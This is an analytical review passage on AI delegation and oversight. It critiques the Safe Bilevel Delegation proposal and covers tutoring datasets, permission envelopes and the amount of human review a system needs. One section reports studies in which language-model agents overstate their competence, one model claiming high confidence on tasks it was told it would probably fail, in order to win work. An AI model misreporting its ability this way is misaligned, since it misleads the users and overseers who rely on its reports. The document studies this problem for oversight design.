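Online learning platforms can run such checks on a much larger scale. Schmucker (2025) describes a tutor that learns which hint or explanation to show after a wrong answer. An earlier study of this tutor on CK12.org evaluated policies offline using 4.8 million help requests from more than 190,000 biology students, then tested the learned policy live with more than 20,000 students. The 2025 study found that choosing the most helpful response to each question improved results, but tailoring it to the individual student added little. If that holds elsewhere, giving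 every student the same response to a given question may be good enough, and such a policy is much easier to test.

Handing a student to a human tutor doesn't always help. In a 2026 analysis of human tutoring on request, the estimated effects of individual sessions ranged from about 21 percentage points worse to 20 points better. Some of that spread is probably noise, but students with less prior knowledge gained more on average, so prior knowledge might be useful for deciding who should see a tutor.

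### What the ASSISTments records can and can't test

Researchers without their own tutoring program often use public datasets of student work. One of the best known covers the 2009–2010 school year on ASSISTments, a free maths platform that began at Worcester Polytechnic Institute. The most widely used part of the dataset records about 4,200 students practising one skill at a time, typically until they answered several questions in a row correctly.

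Each row identifies the student, the problem and the skill. It records whether the first attempt was right, how many attempts and hints the student used, and how long the first response took. It also records whether the problem is a main problem or one of the smaller steps the program offers to students who need help.

The original ASSISTments file had about 525,000 rows, and nearly a quarter of them were duplicates. Duplicates can inflate a model's accuracy because the model can predict a repeated answer by copying the previous one. A model that is right 75% of the time on new answers would score about 81% if it copied every duplicate correctly. ASSISTments later released a corrected file, but a problem that involves two skills can still appear on two rows with the same answer, so researchers need to merge those rows before testing a model.

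The file has no separate pre-test or post-test. It can show whether a model predicts the next practice answer, but not whether a student remembered the skill a month later or could use it on a different kind of problem. Students who do well finish early, so the later attempts come mostly from struggling students. Average accuracy could therefore fall from one attempt to the next even if every student were improving.

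The file also doesn't record which other exercises a student could have received, or how likely each one was. Importance sampling needs those probabilities, and estimating them afterwards brings back the risk of hidden confounding. The file doesn't show when a teacher stepped in to help, so researchers can't use it to tell whether handing a student to a person would have worked better than another exercise. To test either kind of decision, they would need software that makes some of its choices at random, as Refraction did, and a test for students at the end.

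## Safe Bilevel Delegation: one rule proposed for all three sectors

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes testing a single deferral policy for education, medicine and finance, using the ASSISTments records, intensive-care records and share prices. The paper describes a principal agent (an AI system that coordinates a task) and several sub-agents (specialised AI systems that do parts of it). For each part, the principal picks a sub-agent and decides how much authority to give it.

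The first version of the paper, published in April 2026, has a detailed test plan but no results, which Sun promised for a later revision. It mentions in passing that training converged in all three sectors, but it reports no experiment. Most of the mistakes in the plan would take little work to fix before anyone runs it, and other designers of deferral policies could easily make them too.

### How the proposal works

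The sub-agent's authority is set by a number α between 0 and 1, called the delegation degree. At 0, the sub-agent only makes a recommendation and a human decides. At 1, it acts without review. In between, the system blends the sub-agent's action with a standard one. If a trading agent proposes putting 10% of a portfolio in one share and the standard action is 2.5%, an α of 0.8 puts 8.5% in that share. Blending works for portfolios, but an α of 0.8 has no obvious meaning for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give penicillin.

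The safety loss *S* is the share of decisions that break the sector's safety rules, and the efficiency loss *E* is the cost of doing the task badly or not finishing it. A neural network looks at each situation and sets a weight λ between 0 and 1 for safety. Sun then solves two problems, one inside the other, which is what "bilevel" means:

- Inner problem: find the deferral policy that minimises λ*S* + (1 − λ)*E*, subject to P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ in every situation.
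- Outer problem: find the λ that minimises the same sum, given the policy that the inner problem returns.

Sun sets δ at 0.05, so up to 5% of decisions may be unsafe. In the 8,850 admissions set aside for the medical test, that would allow about 440 unsafe decisions. λ is meant to rise when a situation becomes riskier, which would lower α and return authority to the principal or a human.

| | Medicine | Finance | Education |
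|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MIMIC-III, 58,976 admissions | Daily prices of 40 S&P 500 companies, 2010–2023 | ASSISTments 2009–2010, 4,217 students |
| Unsafe action | Treatment conflicts with a recorded allergy | More than 10% of the portfolio in one share | Material far above the student's estimated level |
| Cap on α | 0.70 when a severity score exceeds 20 | 0.80 when 30-day volatility exceeds 25% | 0.60 after three wrong answers in a row |
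| Efficiency measure | Match with the attending physician's final decision | Return relative to volatility (Sharpe ratio) | Gain from pre-test to post-test |
| Baselines | Five, described below | The same five | The same five |

The simplest baseline keeps α at 0.5 for every case. Two others use reinforcement learning, one with safety limits fixed during training and one without any. The fourth, MaAS, chooses how to arrange the agents before deployment and doesn't adapt afterwards. The last is SBD with λ fixed at 0.5. The plan doesn't compare SBD with a human working alone or with current practice.

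### Why the caps can't show which policy is safer

A policy that always sets α at 0.5 gets full marks for staying within the caps, because 0.5 is below all three. SBD does too, because it clips α, lowering it to the cap whenever the network outputs a higher value.

Any difference in safety has to come from the rules on allergies, concentration and difficulty, which clipping doesn't enforce. Suppose α is 0.9 and a sub-agent recommends penicillin for a severely ill patient who is allergic to it. Clipping lowers α to 0.7 but doesn't change the recommendation. Sun's claim that clipping guarantees the safety constraint in high-risk cases "by construction" is true only for the caps on α.

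In finance, even the concentration rule may not separate the policies, because the simplest baseline could well have a perfect safety record. Two of the three sub-agents each buy 10 of the 40 shares. If they split the money equally, each share gets exactly 10%, which the rule allows. With α at 0.5 and the other half of the money spread equally over all 40 shares, a sub-agent would have to propose putting more than 17.5% in one share to break the rule.

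Sun's main score has a different fault. It is the area under a curve that plots safety against efficiency for five values of δ, from 0.01 to 0.30. But the algorithm applies the safety constraint only in the clipping step, and the cap Sun gives doesn't depend on δ. Apart from random variation in training, all five settings would produce the same policy, so the curve would be a single point.

Clipping alone could also confirm Sun's hypothesis that the system will give sub-agents less authority over struggling students, with an average α at least 0.15 lower. If the policy always chose full authority, clipping would leave α at 1 for most students and reduce it to 0.6 for struggling ones. This difference of 0.4 would pass the test even if the system had learned nothing about struggling students.

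### Limits that tighten with risk

The idea behind the caps is still good, because a limit that tightens with risk can allow routine work and still restrict an agent when mistakes would do the most harm. A fixed limit always has to be loose enough for the largest legitimate action on an ordinary day, as Citigroup's $4 billion order limit was.

Such a limit works only if the system can measure risk in time. Sun's medical cap depends on APACHE-II, a severity score that hospitals normally calculate from a patient's first day in intensive care. The plan replaces it with the total length of the patient's stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves or dies. A patient who dies within hours has a short stay, so the system would class some of the sickest patients as low-risk and leave α uncapped.

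The plan also averages each laboratory result over the whole admission, so the system would base its decision partly on results from later days. It assigns patients to specialists by the first digits of their diagnosis codes. The codes for pneumonia, 480 to 486, begin with 4, so pneumonia patients would go to the cardiology agent.

The finance cap, by contrast, reacts late. Suppose share prices usually move by 0.5% a day and then start moving by 3% a day. Volatility calculated from the past 30 days of squared returns wouldn't pass 25% until the eighth day of these larger moves, and the sub-agent could trade with full authority until then. A measure based on the past few days would react sooner but set off more false alarms.

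### Why the safety weight learns the wrong lesson

The outer problem should teach the network when to be careful. But the network's own choice of λ decides how much each loss counts towards its score, so it can improve the score by giving no weight to the loss that is harder to reduce. Suppose there are only three possible policies:

| Policy | *S* | *E* | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
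|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate nothing | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Delegate routine cases | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| Delegate nearly everything | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.065 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0.5, the solution to the inner problem is the middle policy, a sensible choice with a score of 0.055. But setting λ to 1 in the outer problem lowers the score to zero, the best possible, because the inner solution is then to delegate nothing. This assumes that a decision left to a human never counts as unsafe, which is how Sun describes the trade-off.

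Different numbers could push λ to 0 instead, but it would still go to an extreme. For each policy, the score is a straight line in λ. At each λ, the inner problem selects the policy with the lowest score, and the resulting lower edge of the lines reaches its minimum at one end of λ's range.

The equations also remove the influence of context. Sun defines *S* and *E* as averages over all situations, then multiplies them by λ and averages again, so only the average λ matters. Setting λ to 0.9 for the sicker half of patients and 0.1 for the rest leads to the same policy as setting it to 0.5 for everyone.

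Sun's step-by-step algorithm seems to avoid this by calculating the losses case by case, but that trains the network to do the opposite of what Sun intends. When λ rises slightly in a situation, the score there changes in proportion to *S* − *E*. Training therefore lowers λ wherever the safety loss is larger than the efficiency loss, and those situations are often the dangerous ones, where λ should rise.

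A standard method for constrained problems corrects the direction. The institution sets a limit on the rate of harm, and the policy minimises *E* + λ*S*, with λ now free to exceed 1. After each round of training, the program updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (measured harm rate − limit))

The weight λ rises while harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. If each group of patients or customers has its own λ, the system can be more careful with the groups for whom it is more dangerous.

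### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

Sun's central theorem is that a higher λ never leads to a less safe policy. Sun proves this by assuming that a higher λ never leads to a higher safety loss at the optimum, which is nearly the same statement. A weaker version holds without the assumption.

Let λ′ be higher than λ. The best policy at λ has losses *S* and *E*, and the best policy at λ′ has losses *S*′ and *E*′. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

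λ*S* + (1 − λ)*E* ≤ λ*S*′ + (1 − λ)*E*′

λ′*S*′ + (1 − λ′)*E*′ ≤ λ′*S* + (1 − λ′)*E*

Adding the two lines and simplifying gives *S*′ − *S* ≤ *E*′ − *E*. If *S*′ were greater than *S*, *E*′ would also have to be greater than *E*. The second policy would then be worse on both measures, so it couldn't be the best at λ′. Therefore *S*′ is no greater than *S*.

This proves the result for average safety when one fixed λ applies to everyone. Sun's theorem is that raising λ doesn't reduce safety in any situation, which can be false. Suppose one policy's rate of unsafe decisions is 0% for half the patients and 5% for the other half, while another policy's rate is 1% for both halves. Raising λ may switch the system from the first policy to the second. The average rate then falls from 2.5% to 1%, but the rate for the first half rises from 0% to 1%.

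Another theorem is that the inner problem converges quickly if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Sun concedes that this condition may not hold for the neural networks in the plan.

### Who is accountable in a chain of agents

A sub-agent can pass part of its task to another agent, which raises the question of who answers for a mistake. Sun gives each agent a share of the accountability. With two sub-agents, the shares are:

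*w*₁ = α₁(1 − α₂)

*w*₂ = α₁α₂

Sun states that the shares always add up to 1, but they add up to α₁. If both degrees are 0.5, each sub-agent has a share of 0.25, which leaves half the accountability unassigned. That half belongs to the principal, which kept half the authority, so adding a share *w*₀ = 1 − α₁ corrects the sum. In the appendix, Sun notices that the sum is wrong for a chain with one sub-agent and changes the definition for that case, but doesn't correct longer chains.

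Sun also gives an upper limit on any one agent's share. The limit is valid, although a step in its proof is wrong. The highest α in the chain is a simpler and tighter limit. The plan is to check Sun's limit on 10,000 random chains, which would find no violations and would miss both the faulty proof and the missing accountability. Adding up the shares in a single chain would reveal the missing accountability.

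A more serious objection is that, even if the sum were correct, a hospital could reduce its share of the blame by delegating more. If every α is 1, the last agent in the chain is fully accountable and the principal isn't accountable at all. Tomašev and colleagues instead propose that responsibility should pass back up the chain. If agent A hires B, and B hires C, then B answers to A for C's mistakes and can seek compensation from C. B also checks C's work and signs a report on it, and A checks both B's work and that report.

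For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a human to renew its authority. This gives each agent or its owner a reason to check the work it hands on. They also warn against putting human experts in a chain merely to take the blame for results they can't control.

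Sun's formula might still help investigators describe how much each agent influenced a decision. But influence is different from liability, and a firm that gives away all its influence should still be liable for giving it away.

### Scores that can't reward a better decision

The medical efficiency measure gives a sub-agent credit for matching the attending physician's final decision. A sub-agent loses credit if it recommends a better treatment than the physician chose, so it scores highest by copying the physician. As with Utah's prescription renewals, agreement with physicians doesn't show whether patients do better.

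The measure also can't show how much delegation helps. If it scores the final decision, deferring every case earns a perfect score, because the physician makes every decision. If it scores the sub-agent's recommendation, changing α doesn't change the score.

The measures in the other sectors are better in principle but don't fit the data. ASSISTments has no pre-test or post-test from which to calculate a gain. The share prices could have survivorship bias if Sun takes the 40 companies from the current index. Sun also predicts that in the 2020 crash, SBD's worst loss will be no greater than that of a cautious strategy called risk parity. Risk parity is one of SBD's own sub-agents, so SBD could meet this prediction by choosing it throughout.

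Sun deserves credit for stating in advance what would count as failure, which would make it hard to present a disappointing result as a success. SBD fails in a sector if it doesn't beat every outside baseline on the main score, if removing the outer problem changes that score by less than 1%, or if safety doesn't rise steadily with λ.

However, one prediction needs rewriting because it compares two identical systems. Sun expects a version with λ held at 0.5 to beat a version without the outer problem in at least two sectors, but the version without the outer problem also has λ fixed at 0.5. Any difference in their scores would be due to chance, so even an excellent method would fail this test about half the time.

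### Checking each action

SBD's clipping restricts how much authority an agent has but not what it does with that authority. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, start from the action instead. They define a delegation envelope, which is the set of actions that an institution has approved in advance. An action is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions:

- It does what the user asked.
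- It relies on permitted evidence.
- It follows an approved method.
- The agent has the authority to take it.

The paper's example is an agent that rebooks business travel. It may hold a new ticket if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must escalate anything else. A medical envelope could similarly exclude penicillin for allergic patients, whatever the agent's general level of authority.

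The system often can't be certain that an action meets all four conditions, so Armesto and Kolb require a higher probability that it does when the action is more serious. If an agent is 98% sure of each condition and the four are independent, it is only about 92% sure that all of them are met. That might be enough for drafting an e-mail but not for sending a payment.

Armesto and Kolb also point out that two permitted actions can be forbidden in combination. A bank may let an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment. Sun's rule checks each decision separately, so it would miss an employee doing both. Armesto and Kolb report no experiments, and someone still has to write down the conditions for every kind of task.

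Tomašev and colleagues apply similar limits to permissions. Agents can have standing access for routine tasks that are easy to reverse. In high-stakes work, they get access only for the current task, often with a person's approval. An agent that delegates part of its task can pass on only the permissions that part needs. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system cancels access along the whole delegation chain. They also want mandatory checks on tasks such as financial transactions, because agents competing on speed and price have a reason to skip them.

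### Agents that overstate their competence

A principal needs to know which sub-agents are reliable, but asking them is risky if they benefit from being chosen. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents, three of which greatly exaggerated their quality. Picking the agent with the highest claimed quality gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for picking at random. Picking by true quality, as if a trustworthy outsider had measured it perfectly, gave 0.95.

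Relying on the agents' claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 simulated settings, mostly those with many large exaggerations. Prakash also ran a test with real language models, but on just ten tasks, and choosing by verified quality did no better than choosing at random.

There is more direct evidence that a language model will exaggerate when it has a reason to. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, had a model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task. They told the model its true chance of success. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

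On real maths questions, the model's average stated confidence was 9.6 percentage points above its accuracy when the researchers simply asked for it, and 19.2 points above in the game. When its stated confidence was at least 90%, its answers were right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74% within it. Arghal and colleagues calculated that a trusting user would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegation because of the exaggeration. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew the pattern of exaggeration, because the model's reports no longer contain enough information to separate good cases from bad ones. The calculations assume a user who follows a fixed mathematical rule, so real people might lose more or less.

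Telling agents to be more cautious may not solve the problem. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted one sentence expressing either confidence or doubt about the answer into a model's reasoning, just before the model decided whether to answer or ask a tool for help. Across nine open-weight models, the rate of requests for help was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher with doubt than with confidence. But only 42% of the changed decisions were appropriate, judged by whether the model could answer correctly without help, which is 2 points better than chance. A system could therefore reach its target deferral rate this way and still defer mostly the wrong cases.

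*MetaCogAgent* (2026) reports more favourable results for self-assessment. Its agents handed on 218 of 700 tasks, including 10.5% of the easy ones and 41.5% of the hard ones. Of those 218, 83.5% went to an agent with higher accuracy. So agents in some systems can usefully judge their own limits, but a system that rewards agents for taking on work needs independent evidence of their ability.

The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Both would help a principal check an agent's record. A cap on α helps too by limiting the damage when nobody notices an exaggeration, but it also reduces the benefit when the agent is good. Fudenberg and Liang (2026) show in *Friend or Foe* that, in their basic model of an AI that may be working for or against its user, any gain in the best case requires an equal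 loss in the worst case.

### When human corrections hide an agent's weakness

Even a verified record can mislead if it includes work that someone else has corrected. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If an agent is right with probability *r* and reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors, the quality of the finished work is:

finished quality = *r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

If an agent is right two-thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, the finished work is 90% correct. If the principal extends the agent's authority because of the 90% and removes the reviewers, only 67% of the work will be correct. Authority should therefore depend on the agent's success rate before correction. The early safety record of Utah's renewals has the same weakness.

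Azevedo also works out how much review a system needs. To reach a target quality *q*, reviewers must check at least this share of the work:

(*q* − *r*) / [(1 − *r*)*c*]

If an agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors, they have to check about 85% of cases to reach a target of 80% accuracy. If they caught only half the errors, checking every case would raise accuracy to only 77.5%. SBD doesn't include this calculation and sets no limit on how many cases its human fallback can handle.

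Azevedo's rule for dividing up work is less convincing. It gives an agent the most work where its success rate is about 75%, and less than a third as much where it is 99%. That's an odd way to decide what to delegate, though it might be a reasonable way to place reviewers, since they find little to correct in excellent work. The evidence for the theory comes mostly from simulations.

### A repaired test plan

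A better version of SBD would start with hard limits that block certain actions whatever the value of α, such as prescribing a drug that conflicts with an allergy, taking an oversized holding or setting an exercise that is far too difficult. Every policy in the comparison should have the same limits, so that differences in the results don't come from the limits themselves. Researchers would then measure the harm that remains. For yes-or-no decisions, three options should replace α: the agent acts, the agent acts after a human check, or a human decides.

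The test needs to compare SBD with the five baselines that apply to any deferral policy, from the human alone to current practice, and with a caps-only policy specific to SBD. The caps-only policy gives sub-agents full authority in ordinary cases and lowers α to the cap in risky ones. It needs no learned weight, so if SBD can't beat it, solving the outer problem isn't worthwhile.

| | Medicine | Finance | Education |
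|---|---|---|---|
| Risk measure | Severity from the first day's measurements | Price swings over the past few days | Recent wrong answers |
| Human decisions to record | Doctors' choices made without seeing the AI's advice | Traders' choices in simulated crises | Teachers' choices of the next activity |
| Main outcome | Survival and serious complications | Worst loss and return after costs | Score on a later test without help |
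| First test | Run beside doctors without affecting care | Simulated trades at live prices | Randomised trial |

Researchers can't check P(safe) ≥ 0.95 in every situation, because most exact situations occur only once. They can choose a few important groups in advance, such as patients with kidney failure, and check each one. If 59 randomly chosen cases from a group include no unsafe decisions, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of decisions in that group are unsafe. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 such cases. If the sample includes any unsafe decisions, researchers need more cases.

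The plan should also include a sub-agent that exaggerates its ability. The principal would see the sub-agent's claims, its finished work and a random sample of its uncorrected work. A good policy should learn to rely on the sample and reduce the sub-agent's authority, even while reviewers' corrections hide its mistakes in the finished work.

Education is the best place to start testing SBD, because randomised trials there are quick and carry little risk. A trial comparing SBD with the caps-only policy would need about 800 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, if a pre-test explains half the variation in final scores. A good result would justify further work on the method, but the medical and financial versions would still need their own trials.
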